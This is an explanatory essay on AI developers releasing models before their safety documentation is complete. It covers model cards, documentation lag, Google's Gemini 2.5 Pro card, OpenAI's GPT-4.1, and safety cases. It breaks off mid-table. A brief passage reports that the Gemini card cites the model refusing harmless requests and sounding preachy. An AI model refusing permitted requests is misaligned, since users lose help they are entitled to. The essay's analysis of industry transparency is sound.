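# Releasing AI systems before their safety documentation is complete

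## What safety documentation is and how it falls behind a release

Safety documentation consists of the records and reports in which an AI developer describes how it built a model, how it tested the model for harm, what the tests found and why it considers the model fit to release. Developers keep some of this material internal and publish the rest, chiefly the model card and the system card, usually as a PDF or a web page. California and the European Union now legally require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks, but documentation for most other models is still largely voluntary.

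Release and documentation often run on separate schedules. A company can open a model to millions of people in an afternoon, while its account of the testing may come weeks later, be very short, or never appear. A missing document is less serious if the company tested the model thoroughly and is only slow to publish the results than if it never ran the tests, but outsiders can't tell which is the case without a document to read.

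### The documents in the order in which they arise

While training a model, engineers keep a training log of dated notes on the settings they chose, the crashes, the data they swapped, and when they went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model). They write it for themselves and the next shift, to help decide whether to carry on, restart or change something, and outsiders rarely see it.

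Evaluation reports come next. Testers inside the company, or specialists it hires, run specific tests on a named version of the model and record their methods and results. The managers who decide on the release read these reports. If the developer has a safety framework, the managers also compare the results with its thresholds. A safety framework is a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a risk reaches a threshold. When outside researchers can get the reports, they use them to repeat the tests.

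In a safety case, the developer's safety staff argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This argument is needed because a test result alone does not establish whether a model is safe enough. Senior managers or a regulator read the safety case before they approve the release.

Most people who complain that a developer has published nothing mean that it hasn't published a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, asked developers to release every model with a record of one or two pages. It proposed nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. It also asked developers to break results down by group, since an average can hide a failure. In its sample card for a smile detector, the software was wrong far more often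 when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other people as smiling.

Mitchell and colleagues also listed the card's intended readers. Programmers would use it to design products around the model, organisations to decide whether to adopt the model, and people affected by the model to seek a remedy. They intended developers to release the card with the model, after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. They conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits.

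A model is only one part of a product, and *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an engine that goes nowhere without wheels and steering. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, which covers the model together with its safeguards, risk evaluations and conditions of deployment. Risk managers at a company that buys an AI system can use the weaknesses listed in its system card to decide where a person must check the output. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, while Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" and Google mostly publishes model cards, so a search for a "system card" may miss documentation published under another name.

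Developers keep changing a system after release, and each change calls for a change record, which is a dated entry stating what changed, why, who approved it and which tests they repeated. Engineers and product managers write these entries, and customers need them to decide whether to retest their own products. Google keeps a public log for its Gemini API, the interface through which programmers use its models. The entry for 14 April 2026 announces a new version of a robotics model, lists its new abilities and gives the old version's shutdown date. A full change record would also name the approver and list the repeated tests.

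### Why the writing comes late

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) offers several explanations for poor documentation. Good documents need dedicated staff, and companies in a hurry treat them as secondary to the product. Disclosing details of training methods and data can help rivals. Engineers, safety teams and communications teams each hold part of the information, on internal wikis and in separate reports, and combining it is nobody's regular job. Readers have few ways to check whether a document is complete, so a developer faces few consequences for a poor one. The paper drew on public documents, without information from inside the companies, but interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, cited in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine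 learning systems.

Developers also have a financial reason to hurry. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, points out that a developer recovers a significant part of a leading model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. Ball seems to have had government limits on access in mind, but delaying a launch by a week to finish a system card would have the same effect.

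### Documentation debt

The idea of treating postponed work as debt comes from software. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the long-term burden of moving quickly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied it to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google. They argued that a team can have sound reasons to take on debt but has to service it, and they listed better documentation as one way to reduce it, along with tidier code and better tests. They were most worried about hidden debt, which compounds without anyone noticing.

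They argued that machine learning is especially prone to it because the parts of a model depend on one another. A small change to one input or setting can shift the model's behaviour somewhere else, which they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also gave examples of awkward facts that a system can depend on, such as an input that was logged wrongly from 14 to 17 September, or another that has no data before 7 October. An engineer who was there can write down such a fact in a minute, but a newcomer a year later might need days to work it out, if the evidence still exists.

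In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the term "documentation debt" for the training data of large language models, and noted that earlier work had applied the notion to code. They wrote that developers incur this debt when their datasets are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget could cover.

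The term "documentation debt" also fits released models, where it means documentation that a developer owes for a system already in use and that becomes harder to produce over time. Size contributes less to the difficulty than it does with datasets. One problem is that people leave. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study in which practitioners valued written records of datasets partly because knowledge may otherwise be lost when a colleague departs. Developers also replace checkpoints, and if they have deleted the tested version, nobody can rerun a test on it to supply missing results. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* and warn that technical debts in AI can go unnoticed until they surface as a failure.

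The debt metaphor fits safety documentation less well than it fits code. A team that takes shortcuts in its code does much of the resulting slow, irritating maintenance itself. When safety documentation is unfinished, much of the burden falls on users, who never agreed to the shortcut.

### Counting the delay

Documentation lag is the number of days between a model's first availability to outside users and the publication of its safety document:

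documentation lag = date of publication − date of first outside access

If a developer releases a model on 1 June and publishes its card on 22 June, the lag is 21 days. Disputes arise over the start date, because developers release models in stages and name the stages differently.

In the March 2025 version of its documentation page *experimental models*, Google offered experimental models to all users but told them not to use the models in production, meaning in finished products with real customers. It also reserved the right to replace one model with another without notice. A "preview" is also an early version, but companies may already charge for it. "General availability" is the stage at which the developer supports the model for ordinary commercial use. In *model versions*, Google Cloud uses "stable" for a publicly released model that it supports for production use from the release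 date.

One model can pass through several of these stages. Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, a copy of Google's change log, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "public experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and as a "public preview" with billing on 4 April. Both versions have the date stamp 03-25 in their names. The lag is ten days longer if it is counted from the first date rather than the second, and a developer that counts from general availability can report no lag for a card that came out months after people began to use the model.

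A safety document's delay should be counted from the day outside users get access to the model, even if the developer calls the release experimental, because dangerous instructions from an experimental model are no less harmful. Google has some reason to count from a later date, since it releases experimental models to gather feedback, and a long document on a version that may be gone next week is a poor use of a safety team's time. The count should not start when the developer invites experts to test a model before launch, since that would make a card late just because testers were let in early. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that OpenAI began recruiting such experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch.

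### Five kinds of gap

The number of days by which safety documentation lags a release does not show what the missing document would have contained. Five different gaps can explain a missing or inadequate document, and they differ mainly in who knows what.

If a developer releases a model without running a test, it is guessing at the result, and users or outside researchers may be the first to find the problems the test would have caught. Testing can also be unfinished at release. Chen reports that red-teaming of GPT-4o, in which people attack a model to find its faults, ran from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so some of that work came after the public had it. Chen also cautions that for many models nobody has disclosed how long outside testing lasted, and that testers given access seven days before launch may not have tested for all seven.

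Sometimes testers run tests without writing up the results. Only a few people then know what the tests found, and the managers who approve the release depend on what those people remember to mention. Users may never learn about a weakness the testers found that affects them. Researchers have no written method to repeat, and the developer may lose the finding when a tester changes jobs.

A complete but unpublished report is less alarming than an incomplete one, provided that the people who approved the release read it. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that system cards have become the public account of a release even when the evidence that matters most to the decision is not fully public. Withholding a report can be sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help an attacker do the same. But users then have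 to take the developer's word for the result, and outside researchers can't catch errors in the method. The developer also gets no credit for the work and may miss a legal deadline.

Thin documentation is common, at least among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded of these models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of 11 January 2026. It found a card for 498 of them and safety-specific fields for 376, or 75.2 per cent. That share may overstate how much safety information the cards contain, since the analysis relied on keywords, which can appear in uninformative sentences. Many cards warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without giving a test method or an observed failure.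 A model's download count explained less than one per cent of the variation in how much governance material its card contained.

Mamirov and colleagues reached a similar result with 100 Hugging Face cards. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, while over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture. They scored the documents of several large developers, including Anthropic and xAI, at around 80 per cent for completeness. Language models assigned those scores from search results, grading how fully the documents covered a topic, not whether they were accurate. A thin card may leave users feeling informed when they are not. It gives researchers nothing to reproduce, and it lets the developer meet a documentation requirement without answering the hard question.

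A card goes out of date when the developer changes the model without updating the card, which Mamirov and colleagues say is usual after major updates. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card shows how much a model can change between versions. It covered software that scores online comments for abuse. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so anyone who judged version 5 by results from version 1 would have underestimated it. When an update makes a model worse, users rely on assurances that apply only to the earlier version. Researchers may compare two versions thinking they are the same, and the developer has no sound baseline for judging its next change. The card may not match the model even on release day because, as Chen notes, the checkpoint that testers received may differ meaningfully from the one that the public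 gets.

### An invented release with four open items

Suppose a company releases a chatbot model called Heron to the public on 1 June and publishes its system card the same day. Heron's documentation lag is zero, but four items in the card are still open.

Nobody has begun testing whether Heron can help someone make a biological weapon, although the card lists that test as "in progress". The card lists tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, as "complete", but the results are in a spreadsheet and the release committee heard only that there were no serious problems. An outside firm has delivered a cybersecurity report, which the committee read in full, and the company is removing details of working attacks before publishing it. The figures on how often Heron refuses harmful requests come from a checkpoint of 2 May, but the company then trained the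 model for two more weeks to stop it from refusing harmless questions.

The biological test could obviously hide a danger. So could the refusal figures, even though they look finished, because training a model to refuse less in one area may make it refuse less in others, and the company has not checked whether this happened. The spreadsheet is harder to judge, since "no serious problems" might be a fair summary or might cover six successful attacks out of 200, all of them on requests about explosives. Until someone writes up the results and the committee reads them, the spreadsheet could also hide a danger. The cybersecurity report only delays outside scrutiny, because the people who can stop the release have seen the evidence. The delay is still harmful if the outside firm made a mistake that other researchers would have spotted.

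For each item the company needs an owner, a due date and a consequence if the owner misses it. The entries might look like this:

| Open item | Gap | Owner | Due | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons test | Not done | Head of risk testing | 8 June | The company blocks laboratory questions until it has a result |
| Jailbreak results | Done, not written up | Engineer who ran the tests | 4 June | The release committee reopens its decision and reads the spreadsheet |
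| Cybersecurity report | Written up, not published | Head of publications | 22 June | The company publishes a summary and its reason for withholding the rest |
| Refusal figures | Published, out of date | Head of evaluation | 10 June | The company returns to the 2 May checkpoint |

The owner should be a named person, since a department can miss a date without anyone having to explain why. The cybersecurity report can wait longest because the least depends on it. Each consequence of missing a due date has to reduce the company's revenue or embarrass it, or the company will have little reason to meet the date. The company also has to be able to carry out the consequence. For example, it can return to the 2 May checkpoint only if someone has kept it.

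## Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1: documents deferred or declined

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-4.1, both without a safety document. Google published a model card 22 days after outsiders could first use its model, while OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need one. Both companies had promised governments that they would report on their models. Both gave reasons for going ahead, and some of those reasons are better than their critics acknowledged.

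### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, announced it as Google's most intelligent model and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google opened the model to all its free users, saying in a post quoted by TIME that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

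That same week, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement, and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, it might be closer still, and without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had checked.

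Google then published its documents in stages. The table gives the delay both from the experimental release and from 4 April, when Google began charging for a "preview" of the model.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days from experimental release | Days from paid preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Model card | 22 | 12 |
| 28 April | Longer card with details of specific evaluations | 34 | 24 |
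| 9 May | Updated card that also covers a newer version | 45 | 35 |
| 17 June | Technical report on the model family | 84 | 74 |

Google published documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after people outside the company first got access to the model. It published the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, 34 days after that first access. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also covers the smaller Flash models, and Google was still revising it in December.

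### What Google had promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that Google and several other companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. In the sixth, the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to describe the company's safety tests, including any tests for dangerous capabilities that it could responsibly disclose, and give the results of red-teaming.

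The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force, so they did not lapse when the administration changed in January 2025. Google later claimed "significant progress toward living up to" the commitments in its post *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society*.

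Google made similar promises in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The signatories affirmed a commitment to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also undertook, in numbered paragraphs, to do the following:

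- assess a model's risks at several stages, including "before deploying that model or system" (paragraph I);
- "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit (paragraph VII);
- explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

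The Seoul definition of frontier AI is broader than the White House's because it includes any model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", even if it isn't better than all of them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that Google had also signed up to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 with a similar clause on public reporting.

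### Whether an "experimental" release counts

The "experimental" label does not exempt Gemini 2.5 Pro from either set of promises. The White House commitment covers "public releases" with no exception for experimental ones, and the public could use this model for free. The model was also new, and Google advertised it as significant.

The remaining question is whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was more powerful than the frontier models of the time. Google's own figures, which it later printed in the model card, mostly favour it. It scored 18.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, against 14.0 for the best rival in the table. But it scored 63.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, against 70.3 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also trailed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Google could cite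 those losses to argue that the model was not more powerful. However, the commitment concerns which model is more powerful "overall", and Kavukcuoglu had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to first place on LMArena, a public ranking of models, by a significant margin. After advertising the model as the best in the world, Google would find it hard to deny that it was at the frontier. Under the Seoul definition, the model would not need to be ahead of its rivals to qualify.

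The critics' case is weaker on timing, because neither text sets a deadline for publication. A report published three weeks or three months after a release is still a report for that release. Paragraph I of the Seoul text requires a company to assess the risks before it deploys a model, but not to publish the assessment by then, and the signatories left "deploy" undefined. The White House came closer to a deadline in its introduction, which described a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and included publishing the test results in that duty, but the sixth commitment itself has no such wording.

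On a strict reading, Google did not miss a date it had agreed to. But it did defeat the stated purpose of the sixth commitment, which is that users should understand the known capabilities and limits of the systems they use. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks had only an announcement full of benchmark scores. The White House had created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their commitments, so journalists and campaigners had to spot lapses themselves.

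### Google's defence

Google defended the release mostly through the press. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune reporters Nolan and Kahn that Google had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that develops the model.

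The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card to the news site TechCrunch. According to TIME's account of the interview, she said that Google had already run safety tests but considered the release experimental. Such a release was meant to put the model out in a limited way, collect user feedback and improve the model before its production launch. Google would publish a card with the completed tests at that launch.

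When the card came out, a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson said that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model family became fully available, and that Google would publish such a report "once per model family".

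This reasoning has some merit, because early users find faults that testers miss and Google was about to change the model, as it did in May. But the need for feedback doesn't explain why those users had to do without results that Google already had. Google could have published a short card for the March version and replaced it later. It did something similar in May, when it published results for the March and May versions side by side in one document.

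Doshi's description of the release as "limited" is also hard to accept because Google had just opened the model to all its free users. And if Google publishes a card only at the production launch, a model that never reaches production won't get one. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite but not Gemini 2.0 Pro, the largest of the three. According to a footnote, Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

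### What the card of 16 April contained

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages. It has one or two paragraphs each on the model's architecture, training data and hardware, then a full page on twelve capability benchmarks, with scores for up to five rival models.

The safety results fill a table of five rows. All five come from automated tests, and each compares the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model two generations older:

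| Test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Rule-breaking answers to text | −3.6% |
| Rule-breaking answers in several languages | −2.1% |
| Rule-breaking answers to images | −4.2% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6% |

Every change in the table is an improvement, but Google reported only the differences between the two models' violation rates, not the rates themselves. The 3.6-point drop for text answers could be a fall from 5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 1.4 per cent for the new model, or from 30 per cent to 26.4 per cent. Elsewhere in the card, Google wrote that the model had "low violation rates", without giving a number. The main safety limitations it acknowledged were that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests and can sound "preachy" when it does.

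Google listed human red-teaming and Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among its tests but gave no results from either. The framework is the company's policy on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation for Google's top AI model" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He worried most about what the missing results might mean, and Kahn and Nolan report that he offered two explanations. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by 16 April. Or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. Google had said that testing took place before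 release, but readers could not tell from the card which tests it meant.

Bankston was also uneasy about the phrase "once per model family". Developers often train a general model further for a special purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave very differently from the original. He feared that if Google published one report per family, it might release such versions without separate results.

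### The longer cards and the cyber alert

Google answered some of Bankston's questions in later model cards. The 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a long Frontier Safety Framework section that explains how Google decides whether a model needs testing.

The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. For example, suppose the critical level were a score of 100 and the alert threshold were 70. If a model scored 60, its successor would have to gain 40 points to reach the critical level. Google considers a jump that large unlikely, so it tests at regular intervals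 and after exceptional gains in capability, rather than testing every model in full.

Google wrote that it had applied this reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" a critical level. It then published results for 2.5 Pro itself. The model had reached no critical level, but it had reached the alert threshold for one of the two cyber levels, the one for how much a model helps human attackers. Working on its own, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy hacking challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google warned that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and said it would test more often and speed up its precautions.

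The model stayed below the critical level, so the assumption held, but the safety margin in cybersecurity was smaller than before. This was the most important safety finding about the model, and the model card of 16 April did not mention it.

It is unclear when Google ran these tests. In its April model card, Google wrote that its evaluations, including those under the framework, took place "prior to release". In the May card it dropped those words and moved the framework tests to their own section. That may have been ordinary editing, but the spokesperson on 2 April had mentioned only development and assurance evaluations, and Google did not date the framework tests in either card. It is quite possible that Google released the model based on its predecessor's results and finished the dangerous-capability tests on the new model later. It is also possible that the results were ready on 25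 March but the write-up wasn't, which would be less serious.

In the May card, Google recalculated the safety figures for the March version with what it called "new and improved evaluations". The improvement on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the improvement in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 to 4.3, while the improvement on text grew from 3.6 to 7.0. The model and the point of comparison were the same as in April, and only the tests had changed. Google rightly warned readers that the two sets of figures are not comparable, but someone who had relied on the first set could not have known how much it depended on the choice of test.

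Google said that its own staff did not run open-ended expert assessments of chemical weapons risks, but that outside testers included chemistry in theirs. It reported only the internal results, so the public got no expert findings on chemical risks, although Google apparently had some from the outside testers.

### The letter from 60 lawmakers

On 29 August 2025, 157 days after the release, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published their open letter. Its signatories included Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, and Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They rejected the "experimental" defence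 outright, and asked Google to do the following:

- define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible;
- publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, with the exact dates of testing.

These demands would repair the weak points in the Seoul text, which has no definition of deployment and no date for publication.

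PauseAI set out the charges more precisely in a background note, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It argued that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I by publishing late and leaving external testing out of the first card, and "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments took part in the testing, even after reporters asked. The second charge is stronger. Nolan and Kahn had asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. Its updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but Google still had not explained whether governments were involved months after being asked directly.

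Google answered only when TIME asked about the letter. It had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute received the model only after 25 March, so its tests could not have informed the decision to release, though they could still have helped Google improve later versions. The Seoul text allows for this, because it says companies should consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and keep their home government informed, meaning the government of the country where they have their headquarters. For Google, that is the United States. Google maintained that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". That statement was accurate, but it would have misled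 most readers because it left out the dates.

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who also signed, compared Google to a carmaker that releases a vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. If Google's account is right, the comparison is unfair, because the company had done at least some of its tests. A closer comparison is a carmaker that runs crash tests but publishes the results three weeks after the cars go on sale. Buyers would have good reason to object to that too, since the first of them had to choose without the results. Croft also asked how much of Google's huge investment in AI went into public safety compared with computing power. That question is relevant to the delay, because a company with Google's resources could finish a seven-page card in time for a launch if it wanted to.

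A member of parliament had already asked in June whether ministers would discuss the Seoul commitments with Google. Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She welcomed Google's plans to publish safety cases but did not say whether the company had complied with the commitments.

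### OpenAI's deep research and GPT-4.1

Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and at the time of the letter xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that his group had picked Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

OpenAI had a delay of the same length as Google's. In February 2025 it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and it published the system card 22 days later. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing", so by its own account it too had tested before launch and published afterwards. When Transformer's writer asked about the testing in the meantime, OpenAI provided some information, whereas Google DeepMind had not replied to similar questions by the time the newsletter came out. OpenAI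 also initially limited the tool to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The private answer to one journalist and the limited launch reduce the harm of the delay a little.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In the same week, it released o3 and o4-mini and published a safety report for them. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI was evidently able to produce a safety report on time when it thought a model needed one.

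OpenAI's claim about capability was sound. Google's May card includes OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4.1 and o3, and GPT-4.1 is behind on all six benchmarks where both models have a score. It scored 66.3 per cent on GPQA diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 83.3 for o3, and 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified against 69.1. OpenAI could also point to the wording of the White House and Seoul commitments, which it had made too. Neither covers a model that is clearly weaker than the leading models.

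### The case for documenting only models that add risk

OpenAI's decision can be defended. If a developer has already tested a strong model for dangerous capabilities and released it, a criminal who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from the release of a weaker one, because he can already ask the stronger model. Fully testing the weaker model would take weeks of specialists' time, which they could spend testing the next model that might be dangerous. Long cards for minor models would also make the important ones easier to overlook. Google applies a similar idea in its alert thresholds, using one model's results to decide how urgently it needs to test another.

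The argument depends on a comparison that outsiders could not check for GPT-4.1. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. The safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, which OpenAI judged to be below the level at which it would withhold a model. Outsiders did not know whether GPT-4.1 also stayed below that level, though OpenAI may well have known.

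GPT-4.1 could pose risks that o3 did not, even though o3 was more capable. Benchmarks measure capability, but the danger to the public also depends on which requests a model refuses. A weaker model that answers nine out of ten harmful requests could do more damage than a stronger one that answers one in a hundred. Models learn to refuse in a separate part of training, so OpenAI's results for o3 are weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 handles harmful requests. Two models can also have different weak spots, so a jailbreak that fails on one may work on the other.

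The company also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether its own model is at the frontier, and it saves time and avoids awkward questions if it decides the model is not. "Frontier" is a relative term, so as the leading models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities drops out of the category without becoming any safer. Frontier risks were never the only reason for a model card, since programmers need to know a model's intended uses and failures even if it could never help anyone build a weapon.

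OpenAI could sensibly have published a short addendum to GPT-4o's system card instead of nothing. Two pages would be enough to say which earlier model's results OpenAI was relying on, how GPT-4.1 compared on a few tests of dangerous capabilities, and how often GPT-4.1 refused harmful requests. The judgement that GPT-4.1 added no risk was a guess unless OpenAI had evidence for it, and writing that evidence down would have taken days at most.

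OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 in May 2025, about a month after the model's release, when it opened its Safety Evaluations Hub. The web page lists OpenAI models' scores on tests of harmful content, jailbreaks, false statements of fact, and whether a model gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's. The public could finally compare GPT-4.1's refusals with those of other OpenAI models. A page of this kind suits smaller releases well because OpenAI can add a model without writing a new report and repeat the tests after an update.

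The hub does not replace a system card. Its four groups of tests leave out biological weapons and hacking, the areas in which the question about GPT-4.1's risk thresholds arose. It also lists scores without explaining why OpenAI decided to release the model. OpenAI chooses the tests, runs them and decides when to update the page, so readers still have to trust the company, although they can now hold it to the scores it has published.

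### Google's cards since Gemini 3

Google has published model cards much more promptly since November 2025. Google DeepMind's index gives the date of each card's latest update, not its first publication, so it shows only the maximum possible lag. For most of the recent models, the latest update came on the day of release, so their cards were not late.

| Model | Release | Date on the card | Longest possible lag |
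|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

Google launched the Gemini 3.5 models around its annual developer conference, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). A late card would have been easy to excuse in such a busy week. The date for Gemini 4 Argon is the date of its announcement, which 9to5Google covered in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). Google restricted access to Argon at first. It may have published a card on the first day and revised it two weeks later, so the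 true lag could be zero.

Google published model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro while both were still previews. It no longer waits for general availability, which is the change the lawmakers had asked for. Public pressure probably contributed, since Gemini 3 Pro came out before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. For models released after that date, the law is a simpler explanation.

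Bankston's fear about specialised versions has mostly not come true. The index has separate cards for models that control a computer, generate images, handle speech and steer robots. One exception is close to the example he gave. Google launched a cybersecurity version, 3.8 Flash Cyber, on the same day as Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (iClarified, September 2026). The cybersecurity version has no entry of its own, although the card for 3.8 Flash may cover it.

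Model cards that are published promptly are also less useful if the dangerous-capability results are in a different document. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework in the same month as the card. The index links only to model cards, so readers have to open each card and look for a reference to such a report to find out whether 3.1 Pro or a later model came with one.

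## Claude Opus 4: release with a key evaluation unresolved

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model could significantly help an amateur obtain a biological weapon. Anthropic had tested for this, but the results were inconclusive, so it released the model with stronger safeguards in case the answer was yes. It disclosed the uncertainty in a long system card published at launch, whereas Google had published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available.

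### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case always concerns a stated use, because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that deployment comes in many types and degrees. A developer may offer access to a model on its own servers or let anyone download it. A safety case that relies on a filter on those servers fails for a downloaded model, because the user can run the model without the filter.

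The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim about the system and its use, splits it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. The writer then lists defeaters, the safety engineers' term for open doubts that could defeat the argument. A defeater stays open until someone answers it with a new test, changes the system, or narrows the claim.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented chatbot, has now started its biological tests and wants to defend this top claim: "Heron, offered as a chat service with its current filter, does not significantly raise the chance that an amateur makes a biological weapon." Its case might look like this:

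| Sub-claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
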